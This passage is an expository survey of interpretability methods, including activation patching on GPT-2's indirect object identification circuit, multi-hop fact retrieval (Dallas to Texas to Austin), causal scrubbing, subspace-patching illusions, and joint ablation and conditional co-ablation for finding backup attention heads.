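The base prompt was the usual one, in which Mary comes first, John comes second and John does the giving. The researchers took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from donor sentences that changed one signal or both:

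- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" repeats an unrelated name in the original position.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the original name in the opposite position.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes both signals.

With further combinations, they covered six cases. The table gives Mary's average lead over John after each swap.

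| Name in the token signal | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Original (John) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Opposite (Mary) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing both signals changed the lead of "Mary" over "John" to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it. Losing the signals alone would have brought the lead close to zero, as removing the heads that produce them did when the circuit ran by itself. The large negative lead means that the name movers used the reversed signals.

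Replacing every component with its value on the fully reversed prompt would move Mary's lead from 3.55 to about −3.55, and replacing the S-inhibition heads alone produced about 95% of that change. Compensation did little to reduce the effect, probably because the backup heads rely on the same signals as the name movers, so the swap misdirected both.

The two signals also combine simply. Let *p* be 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, and let *t* be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the opposite one. Then

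lead ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

with an average error of 7% of the original lead. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the token signal. It seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the name, because donor sentences with a longer opening but the same distance left the lead unchanged (3.57, compared with 3.56).

#### Where the position signal comes from

Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal, so they repeated the experiment one step earlier. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in Mary's lead that patching the S-inhibition heads had caused. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

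The early heads pass on the position of the repeated name and almost nothing about which name it is. An ablation could not have shown this difference, because it would have removed both kinds of information at once. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they can probably get the name there without input from the early heads.

The similar size of the two drops doesn't by itself show that the position signal goes through the S-inhibition heads, since the early heads could have sent it elsewhere. However, path patching showed a direct link from the early heads to the S-inhibition heads' values. Together, the two kinds of test establish that the link exists and what it carries. Wang and colleagues did not confirm from the weights that the duplicate token heads copy position, or work out how the induction heads come to supply it.

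### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A model could answer a question that chains two facts with or without working through them in order. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it could first identify Texas, the bridge entity, and then recall Austin, or it could use a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin. The answer alone doesn't show which it did.

#### Evidence that the bridge entity is present

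*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an indication of multi-step reasoning when a model both identifies the bridge entity internally and uses stored information about that entity to complete the prompt. This is weaker evidence than replacing the intermediate result would give, because a model could do both and still get its answer another way.

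In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced the sequence of steps across layers in six Llama and Pythia models. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To limit shortcuts, they discarded a prompt if the model gave the same answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

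They then copied internal states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity the state represents. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, John Lennon typically became readable at "Imagine" around layer 9, and Yoko Ono at the last token around layer 13 or 14. This is the expected order, unlike the order Liu and colleagues found for four-link questions in the same model, where the answer was readable before the first bridge entity.

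But the bridge entity was about as easy to find when the model failed. It could be found in Llama 3 8B's states in 46% of the correctly answered cases and 46% of the failures. In the failed cases, the model still knew both facts separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that higher layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

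Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could have looked up the second fact. They tested this by taking a state from a later layer, inserting it at an earlier one, and running the model from there. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and token position. That standard is lenient, since a model with 32 layers has almost 500 possible pairs of layers. The result is consistent with the model running out of layers, but it doesn't show that the second step uses the bridge entity.

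#### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this more directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built an attribution graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

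Researchers gave a model a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin would have kept answering "Austin". At least one later step must have used the inserted state to find its capital.

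Suppression tests fit the same account. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the "Texas" features largely unchanged, and the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

#### Two routes with different answers

In the intact run, both routes lead to "Austin", so their contributions add up. The swap separates them, because the route through the state now leads to "Sacramento" while the direct one still leads to "Austin". Suppose the two routes contribute as follows, and the swap preserves the strength of the signal:

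| | Mostly through the state | Mostly direct |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution through the state | 3 | 1 |
| Direct contribution | 1 | 3 |
| "Austin" in the intact run | 4 | 4 |
| "Sacramento" after the swap | 3 | 1 |
| "Austin" after the swap | 1 | 3 |
| New answer | Sacramento | Austin |

Reporting both scores is more informative than reporting only whether the answer changed. In the right-hand column the answer stays the same, but the score for "Sacramento" still rises by 1, so the state influences the output.

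A strong enough inserted signal can change the answer even when the direct route dominates in the intact run. In the right-hand column, a California signal more than three times as strong as normal would produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues chose the strength of their interventions, and some swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger signal. The change to "Sacramento" therefore shows that the route through the state exists and can determine the answer, but not what share of the support for "Austin" came from that route in the intact run.

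#### Is the inserted content a state or an answer?

The inserted features might already represent "Sacramento" rather than California, in which case the model would give the predicted answer without a second step. The experimenter can rule this out with a donor prompt that asks a different question about the state, such as its largest city. If the base prompt still asks for a capital and the model answers "Sacramento", it must have combined the inserted state with the base prompt's question, because the base prompt's original answer is "Austin" and the donor prompt's is "Los Angeles".

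Research that Anthropic published in July 2026 supports this kind of reuse. The researchers report that a set of internal patterns in Claude, which they call the J-space, causally mediates multi-step tasks that the model does without writing out its reasoning. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, so the pattern can't simply be one of those answers. This result doesn't extend to every behaviour that looks like a sequence, because the researchers also say that the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts.

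#### What success rates can show

Measuring how often swaps produce the predicted answer would show how often the intermediate result can determine the output. Lindsey and colleagues offer their cases as existence proofs and say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas example doesn't indicate how common this sequence is.

If 70% of swaps produced the predicted capital, the other 30% could include cases where the direct route was stronger, the swap missed another copy of the state, or later components counteracted the change. With signals of normal strength, the rate would therefore tend to understate how often the model uses the intermediate result. A 70% rate also wouldn't mean that the route through the state supplied 70% of the answer on any one prompt.

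Accuracy on multi-step questions answers a different question, whether models can combine facts at all without writing down intermediate steps. Greenblatt measured this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Few texts would link Tesla directly to radon, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The best results for three of the models were:

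| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance with four linked facts. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround. Newer models may do better.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 are higher because filler text, a count from 1 to 300, followed the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-fact questions and 18% of the three-fact ones. Filler gives the model more positions to work in but no more layers, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same. The improvement suggests that something besides the number of layers limits these models, such as how many attempts at a step they can make in parallel. Accuracy alone can't show whether this explanation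 is right or which components find the intermediate fact.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests one claim about one component. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a systematic version that tests all the claims in an explanation together. The experimenter makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct, then checks that the model still shows the behaviour, rather than checking for a predicted new answer.

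Suppose the explanation is that some components identify the state from the city, others use the state to find the capital, and the rest don't matter. On the Dallas prompt, the experimenter does the following:

1. Replace the components that supposedly represent the state with their values on another prompt about the same state, such as one about Houston.
2. Do the same for the inputs to each of these components, choosing a new prompt for each input that agrees on whatever the explanation says this input carries.
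3. Replace everything that supposedly doesn't matter with values from random prompts.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and compare performance with that of the intact model.

If the explanation is right, the model should still answer "Austin". If performance drops, at least one replacement removed information that the model was using and that the explanation wrongly treated as irrelevant.

Suppose an explanation of the IOI task claims that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with unrelated names in the same positions should then have no effect. When Wang and colleagues did this, Mary's lead fell from 3.55 to 2.45, about 69% of its original value. The claim leaves out the token signal that these heads also carry. The same claim about the duplicate token and induction heads is much better supported, since changing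 the names there had little effect.

#### What passing does not prove

An explanation can pass the test because it contains very little information. For example, if the explanation is that every component depends on every word of the prompt, the test can only replace a component's value with its value on the same prompt, which changes nothing.

An explanation can also pass when it includes a step that the model never uses. For example, it might include a component that identifies Texas but that no later component reads. Replacing that component's value with one from the Houston prompt has no effect, so the test doesn't reject the step. Replacing it with a value for California would expose the mistake, because the answer wouldn't change to "Sacramento". Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged can therefore reveal information that the explanation omits, while swaps that should change the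 answer can reveal steps that it wrongly includes.

These tests can also fail to distinguish values that always occur together. Every prompt about a city in Texas has the same state and capital, so a component that already represents "Austin" would look like one that represents "Texas". An explanation could then place the first step, finding the state, at a point where the model has already finished the second, finding the capital. Donor prompts with different questions about the state would distinguish the two.

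Passing the test also doesn't rule out other routes, for the same reason as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' majority-vote example. The result is an average, so replacements that improve the model's performance on some prompts can hide replacements that harm it on others.

### Dormant pathways in subspace patching

In the IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole output of each head. Other researchers replace only a subspace (one or a few directions within a component's output) to change one piece of information and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a swap can produce the predicted answer through a pathway dormant on normal prompts.

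The following example shows how. A component writes two numbers. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second number, but it is 0 for both states. Another route supplies the answer, and the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" is

1 + 2 × (second number)

The component writes (1, 0) on the Dallas prompt and (−1, 0) on the Oakland prompt. It does not affect the choice between the two capitals, and swapping its whole output leaves the lead at 1.

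Suppose the experimenter now swaps only the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. This replaces their sum with the sum from the Oakland prompt, −1, and keeps their difference from the Dallas prompt, 1. The result is (0, −1), which is not the component's value on either prompt. The lead becomes −1, and the model answers "Sacramento". The information about the state came from the unused number, and the swap moved it into the number that later components read.

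Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The reply weakens the claim that every case meeting the definition is a false explanation, but the successful swap in the example would still mislead someone who wanted to know how the intact model gets its answer. Experimenters can check for this by also swapping the whole component, and by testing whether the part of the direction that later components read differs between the two original prompts. In the example, swapping the whole component has no effect, and the second number is the same for both prompts. Feature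 swaps like the one from Texas to California also change selected directions, so they are open to the same objection in principle. The IOI swaps are less exposed to it because each S-inhibition head received an output that it produces on a real sentence.

### Counterweights respond to swaps

Swapping an intermediate result leaves a signal in place, so it may not activate a backup that responds only when the signal is missing. But it does affect the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, which respond in proportion to the signal. A full swap moves the signal from +1 to −1 on their dose axis, so a counterweight's contribution changes twice as much as it would if the experimenter only neutralised the signal.

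As the core neurons start to signal "false", their counterweights shift towards "true", which opposes the swap. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence than it looks, because the new content produced the predicted answer despite this opposition. If the swap fails, the later steps may still have used the new content while the counterweights cancelled its effect, so a failure is weaker evidence. Freezing the counterweights at their original values can show whether this happened, as it did with A′.

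Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false results also show how much the choice of scale matters. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the core neuron reduced the correct verdict's lead, summed over true and false statements, from 7.78 to 3.67. Ahmad and colleagues count this as 53% of the total effect. But swapping everything would have reversed the verdict and taken the lead to −7.78, and on that scale the core neuron moved the lead only 26% of the way. The same calculation gives 27% to 28% for the other three models, compared with about 95% for the S-inhibition heads on IOI. Further tests would be needed to tell how much of the remaining lead came from other routes and how much from counterweights that offset the swap.

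### Effects that depend on the rest of the run

A swap changes one component while the others still carry information from the base prompt, so its effect can depend on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the noising effect minus the denoising effect, called the interaction, measures this dependence.

Suppose an answer needs both a state signal and a signal that the question asks for a capital, as in an AND gate. If the donor prompt lacks both signals, the interaction for the state signal is 1. If the donor prompt also asks for a capital and differs only in the state signal, the effect is 1 in both directions and the interaction is 0.

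The researchers prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities:

- how much the component's output differs between the two prompts
- how much everything that bypasses the component differs
- how sharply the model's response curves between them

Closely matched prompts keep the first two small. When the donor prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). On IOI in GPT-2 Medium, where the donor prompt used unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15.

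Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction rather than eliminating it. In the Dallas case, an experimenter would put California into the Dallas prompt and Texas into the Oakland prompt. If the two swaps shift the scores by similar amounts, the state's influence depends little on which city is in the prompt. If they don't, the route through the state and the direct route probably affect each other, and neither contributes a fixed share of the answer.

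A donor prompt that closely matches the original can also hide a step. When the donor only exchanged the two names, none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit ranked among the top 26 heads under noising, although one of them ranked second when the donor used unrelated names. Exchanging the names throughout the sentence keeps the repeated name in the same position, so these heads would send nearly the same position signal in both runs. Testing a step that computes position requires a donor prompt that changes the position.

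## Tests that remove several components together

If either of two components can carry out a step, removing one may change nothing, but removing both should stop the behaviour. An experimenter can therefore look for redundancy by comparing the effect of removing both components with the effects of removing each one separately.

Suppose an output depends on components A and B in one of four arrangements. In the first, a chain, A writes 1, B copies A's value, and the output is B's value. In the other three, A and B write in parallel to a receiver that combines their values.

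| Arrangement | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| AND pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| OR pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER pair | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The excess is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses. For the three gates, it is the negative of the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure.

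The OR pair has a positive excess because either component is sufficient without the other. A primary component with a perfect backup would give the same row. Joint removal therefore detects redundancy that single removals don't detect, but it doesn't show which component produced the answer in the intact run.

The chain and the AND pair give identical results, although B uses A's output only in the chain. Joint removal alone can't establish an order, because removing A and B is the same experiment as removing B and A. Denoising can distinguish the two arrangements, because restoring A's clean value also restores B in the chain but not in the AND pair.

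The excess also depends on the measure. Suppose the experimenter records only whether the output is above 0.5. The ADDER pair's output is still above 0.5 with either component missing, but not with both missing, so the pair looks like an OR pair. This is why the logit difference is a safer measure than accuracy.

### Double mutants in genetics

Geneticists use double removals to order the steps of a pathway. In the worm *C. elegans*, 131 cells normally die during development. These cells survive if the worm lacks the gene *ced-3*. A worm that lacks *ced-9* dies, but one that lacks both genes lives, so the loss of *ced-3* overrides the loss of *ced-9*. The usual interpretation is that *ced-9* acts earlier and inhibits *ced-3*, so losing *ced-9* isn't lethal when *ced-3* is also missing.

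This works because the two single mutants look different, so the double mutant can resemble only one of them. Avery and Wasserman set out the logic in 1992. According to *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data*, they assumed that a signal and two genes are each either on or off. They then used the mutants' traits with and without the signal to deduce which gene acts first and whether it activates or represses the other.

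*The combination of the functionalities of feedback circuits* gives two rules for deciding whether the gene whose defect persists in the double mutant acts before or after the other gene. If both single mutants show their defects under the same condition, that gene acts first and activates the other. If the defects appear under different conditions, it acts second and the other gene represses it.

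Neither rule helps when both removals have the same visible result. Removing the duplicate token heads and removing the S-inhibition heads both shrink Mary's lead, so a joint removal that also shrinks it resembles both. An example from flower development shows why inferring an order anyway is risky. In the model in *Topological Structure of Epigenetic Forests in Flower Morphogenesis*, removing the genes *AP3* and *PI* together has the same effect as removing *PI* alone. This match does not show which gene acts first, because it results from an AND-like rule that needs both genes and is already inactive without *PI*.

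*A map of directional genetic interactions in a metazoan cell* describes the same contrast between AND and OR pairs in biology. Removing several proteins from one complex often does no more harm than removing one, while two parallel pathways can compensate for each other until both are disrupted.

#### Combining a removal with a swap

When weakening either of two genes causes the same defect, geneticists can sometimes work out their order using a mutation that leaves one of them permanently active. Weakening *let-23*, *let-60* or *lin-45* leaves a worm without a vulva, while an overactive *let-60* produces extra ones. The overactive gene still has this effect when *let-23* is weakened, but not when *lin-45* is, so *let-60* acts after *let-23* and before *lin-45*.

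The equivalent in a language model is to swap one component's value and remove another component. Suppose the experimenter sets B to −1, and the AND pair multiplies its two values:

| Arrangement | B set to −1 | B set to −1 and A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | −1 | −1 |
| AND pair | −1 | 0 |

B's new value determines the output in the chain whether or not A is present, but has no effect in the AND pair without A. The combined test therefore distinguishes two arrangements that give the same result under joint removal. This is a prediction from an invented model, and compensation could still make the test misleading. If a backup replaced A in the AND pair, the output would stay at −1 and the pair would look like a chain. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to hold any such backup at its intact value.

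### Conditional co-ablation

To remove components together, an experimenter has to know which ones to choose. Gong and colleagues search for them with a method they call conditional co-ablation. It starts from a known set S of primary components and finds others that matter more once S is removed.

Let z(X) be the model's logits with the components in X removed. For each candidate *u*, the method measures the effect of removing *u* in two situations:

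- With S present: D(*u*) = z(nothing) − z(*u*)
- With S removed: D(*u* | S) = z(S) − z(S and *u*)

The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

score(*u*) = E(D(*u* | S)) − E(D(*u*))

Here E measures the size of a change in the logits. If the change for token *i* is *v*ᵢ and the intact model gives that token probability *p*ᵢ, then E is the average over prompts of

Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

where *v̄* is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. A shift common to all tokens counts for nothing, and likely tokens count for more. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so it can detect a head that affects the output in some other way.

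A backup gets a positive score and an irrelevant component gets zero. A component that matters equally in both situations also gets zero, because the subtraction removes the importance it already had.

#### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues' proof that scores from the intact model can miss a perfectly dormant backup uses a constructed model. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. A backup has activation *b* and an irrelevant component has activation *n*. Both activations are 1 on the prompt, and removing a component sets its activation to 0. The logits are

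z = base + (*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*) · *w*

where *w* is the contribution that the primary set normally makes. The irrelevant component doesn't appear in the formula.

In the intact model *q* is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *b*. Removing either component changes nothing, and the gradient for each is zero. The two components also have the same activation, so such a score is the same for both.

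When the experimenter removes the primary set, *q* becomes 0 and the bracket equals *b*. The backup now supplies all of *w*, so the model loses the answer if the experimenter removes the backup too. Removing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

This proves that such cases can exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also applies only to scores that treat each component separately. Comparing components can reveal a backup that is already partly active in the intact model, as the backups in GPT-2 small are.

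#### What the score adds up

The change in a candidate's effect also has an exact interpretation as a sum of interactions. For a candidate *u* and one primary component *s*, the interaction is

I(*u*, *s*) = D(*u*, *s*) − D(*u*) − D(*s*)

where D(*u*, *s*) is the effect of removing both. This is the excess from the first table, calculated for every logit at once. An interaction among three or more components is whatever part of their joint effect the separate effects and smaller interactions leave unexplained. Gong and colleagues show that

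D(*u* | S) − D(*u*) = Σ I(*u* together with R)

where R runs over every non-empty subset of S. With three name movers there are seven such subsets, so the difference adds up three pair interactions, three among three heads and one among all four. The method gets the total without measuring any of them individually, though interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

Interactions among three or more components matter when a backup responds only to a complete failure. Suppose a model has two primary components and a backup, and any one of the three is enough to produce the answer. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so all the pair interactions are zero. The redundancy appears only when all three are removed, as a three-way interaction of 1.

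In GPT-2 small, most of the score's information comes from interactions between pairs of components. A version that used only these interactions found the known backups almost as well, but needed 567 model evaluations per prompt set instead of 283.

#### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on IOI, with the three name movers as the primary set. The other 141 heads were candidates, including the eight that Wang and colleagues had listed as backups. Gong and colleagues measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

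| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Removal effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removal effect with the name movers gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the removal effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The 0.665 is the best result among the standard attribution scores for the intact model. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two situations rather than from the choice of measure, since the researchers got 0.938 when they took the same before-and-after difference of AtP\* scores.

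The method's advantage over the intact model is smaller than it looks in the table. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers in the intact model, and this ranking scored 0.93. Ranking heads by their attention to the right name scored 0.96, but that requires knowing what the backups are supposed to do.

Despite the ROC-AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups ranked among the top eight heads, and six ranked among the top twenty. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be real backups missing from the original list.

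The result depends on which heads the experimenter removes, not just on how much damage this does. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in their effects on the task and the output distribution. When they removed these sets instead, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, worse than chance. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, since holding the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983.

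#### Does it complete the circuit?

A complete circuit should respond to the loss of the name movers as the whole model does. In a circuit without the backups, the drop in logit difference was 0.47 away from the model's drop. Adding the eight top-scoring heads to that circuit reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it to 0.50. The gap for the documented circuit was 0.30.

But the gap shrank further, to 0.18, with the eight heads whose removal had the largest effects once the name movers were gone. Only one of those eight was a documented backup, so a circuit can evidently reproduce the model's response to one removal without containing the right heads.

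The evidence beyond the known backups is weaker. The researchers removed four classes of heads, using three prompt formats for each, and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. They tested the induction and duplicate token heads on continuing a repeated random sequence, and the other two classes on IOI. The method's score correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12: about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. The method therefore gives little guidance about what compensates for two of the early steps in the IOI circuit.

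They also tested eight other models on the repeated sequences. In all eight, removing the four strongest induction heads along with the ten top-scoring heads did more damage than removing the same four along with ten random heads. In three of them, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads instead of the ten top-scoring ones did even more damage.

### Removing the primaries and freezing the backups

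Finding a backup doesn't show which route the intact model used. For that, the most useful control in Gong and colleagues' study combines removal with freezing:

1. Remove the primary components and measure how much of the behaviour survives.
2. Remove them again, but hold the suspected backups at the outputs they had in the intact run.
3. Compare the two results. If the behaviour survives only in the first case, the rescue depended on the backups' response to the removal.

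Four invented models, each with an intact output of 3, show how this differs from removing the backups too. In the first, the dormant backup writes nothing unless the primary's 3 is missing. In the second, the primary writes 2 and the partly active backup writes 1, which rises to 3 when the primary is removed. In the third, the OR partner always writes 3, and the output is the larger of its value and the primary's. In the fourth, the eraser writes −2 in response to the primary's 3, while other components supply a constant 2.

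| Later component | Primary removed | Both removed | Primary removed, later component frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly active backup | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| OR partner | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eraser | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Joint removal gives the same results for the first three models, but freezing distinguishes them. Freezing leaves only what the later component already contributed in the intact run, which is nothing for the dormant backup, 1 for the partly active one and the full 3 for the OR partner.

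The test also distinguishes the primary from the backup, which joint removal does not do. If the experimenter removes the dormant backup and freezes the primary, the output stays at 3, so only the primary is a cause by Halpern and Pearl's definition.

An experimenter can tell a backup from an eraser by removing the later component along with the earlier one. This lowers the model's output further if the later component is a backup, but not if it is an eraser. Freezing the later component isn't enough to distinguish them, because a frozen eraser keeps opposing the earlier component's output after that output is gone.

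On IOI, the rest of the model makes up for 2.24 of the name movers' direct contribution. Freezing the eight documented backups reduces this compensation by 0.57, about a quarter.

Gong and colleagues repeated the test with eight heads chosen in other ways:

| Heads frozen after removing the name movers | Further loss | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
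| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by similarity to the name movers' activity | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by AtP\* with GradDrop | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random sets of eight (average) | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The AtP\* set caused more than twice the loss of the documented backups even though it contained none of them, so a larger loss is not better evidence of a backup. A likely reason is that the set included erasers, which were frozen too. In another version of the test, the researchers chose the heads whose direct contribution changed most after the removal. This set repeatedly included negative name mover 10.7, and freezing the set caused a loss of 1.62.

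The control is therefore strong evidence that the heads it freezes sustained the behaviour by responding to the removal. To conclude that these heads form a second route, an experimenter must also show that they promote the right answer after the removal.

### Removing groups in every combination

The name movers and their backups behave like an OR pair or a primary with a backup. Gong and colleagues found that removing each of the eleven heads separately lowered the logit difference by amounts that added up to 0.67. Removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, 1.9 times that sum. About half of the original logit difference of 2.57 remained, so these heads are not the model's only support for the right name.

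Erramilli found a larger excess with mean ablation on a single template. Removing the name movers reduced the right name's lead by 0.463, and removing the backups reduced it by 0.350, for a sum of 0.813. Removing both groups together reduced it by 1.869. If the intact lead had been 1.5, subtracting the sum of the separate losses would leave the right name ahead by about 0.69, but the joint loss would put the wrong name ahead by 0.37.

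Erramilli also included the two negative name movers, which makes a factorial design possible. In this design, the experimenter removes groups of components in every combination to separate each group's own effect from the interactions between groups. Three groups require only eight combinations, including the intact model.

Across the eight prompt conditions, the excess loss for each pair of groups was approximately:

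| Groups removed together | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The largest excess comes from copy suppression, not redundancy. With mean ablation, removing one of the two groups lowers the right name's lead by 0.30, and removing the other raises it by 2.27. These effects add up to a rise of 1.97, but removing both groups together raises the lead by only 0.14.

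Greater-than-additive damage can therefore come from erasure as well as from redundancy. Removing each component alone helps to distinguish the two, because removing an eraser improves the behaviour, while removing a backup has little effect or does some harm.

The three pair interactions don't fully explain the effect of removing all three groups. A three-way interaction of 0.32 remained with mean ablation, and 0.60 with zero ablation. The interactions also describe whole groups, so they don't show that any particular name mover interacts with any particular backup.

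#### Predicting unseen removals

In a separate study, Erramilli tested whether these interactions help predict the results of other removals. Erramilli used 240 removal patterns, each taking out a subset of the 13 heads, and measured their effects over 256 pairs of names on one template. Erramilli fitted each predictive model to four fifths of the patterns and tested it on the rest.

In the simplest model, each group had its own effect, which could depend on how many of its heads were missing but not on the state of the other groups. The other models added one or more interactions between groups.

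| Interactions included | Average error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 75% |
| Name movers and backups | 0.377 | 77% |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 0.259 | 89% |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.386 | 75% |
| All three | 0.236 | 91% |

Including the interaction between the name movers and their backups improved the predictions only slightly, although the interaction is large when both groups are entirely missing. Most patterns leave some members of one group in place. Erramilli deliberately included more patterns with at least two name movers missing, but few of those would also have removed nearly all eight backups.

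A small average interaction across random removals is therefore weak evidence against a backup route. An experimenter who suspects such a route has to test the specific combination of removals that would disable it. The large interaction with the negative heads is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has another way to find the right name.

### Costs of joint removal

The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total. Chen and colleagues note that repeatedly intervening on combinations could in theory recover every OR gate, but would make circuit discovery computationally intractable. Even the 13 heads in Erramilli's study have 8,192 possible removal patterns, of which the study measured 240.

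Conditional co-ablation avoids this by testing each candidate only twice, plus two runs that all candidates share. On a single GPU, it took about six seconds for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. This shortcut requires the experimenter to already know the primary set. If every component of a step has a complete backup, removing components one at a time won't reveal which ones to start with.

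An incomplete starting set can still be useful. On IOI, starting with only one of the three name movers gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94, as good as starting with all three. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. When Gong and colleagues added one unrelated head to the three name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.92, and when they added four, it fell to 0.74.

Joint removal also pushes the model further from its normal operation. Erramilli gives an example from a small transformer compiled from a known program. The program stores the result of one test as two complementary values, one for true and one for false. Setting both to zero creates a state that never occurs when the program runs normally, and it made the model's outputs match the correct ones less closely than a constant guess would. The failure shows that the output depends on these values, but part of the error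 comes from the impossible state.

The same problem could make unrelated heads look like parts of a redundant pair, if the model still works after either removal but fails when the combined disturbance is too large. Removing random sets of the same size partly checks for this. Gong and colleagues found that losses were roughly additive for these sets, but not for the name movers and backups. On unrelated text, they found that removing the name movers and documented backups changed the model's predictions much less than removing the name movers and eight random heads. The large joint loss on IOI is therefore unlikely to be just general damage from removing eleven heads.
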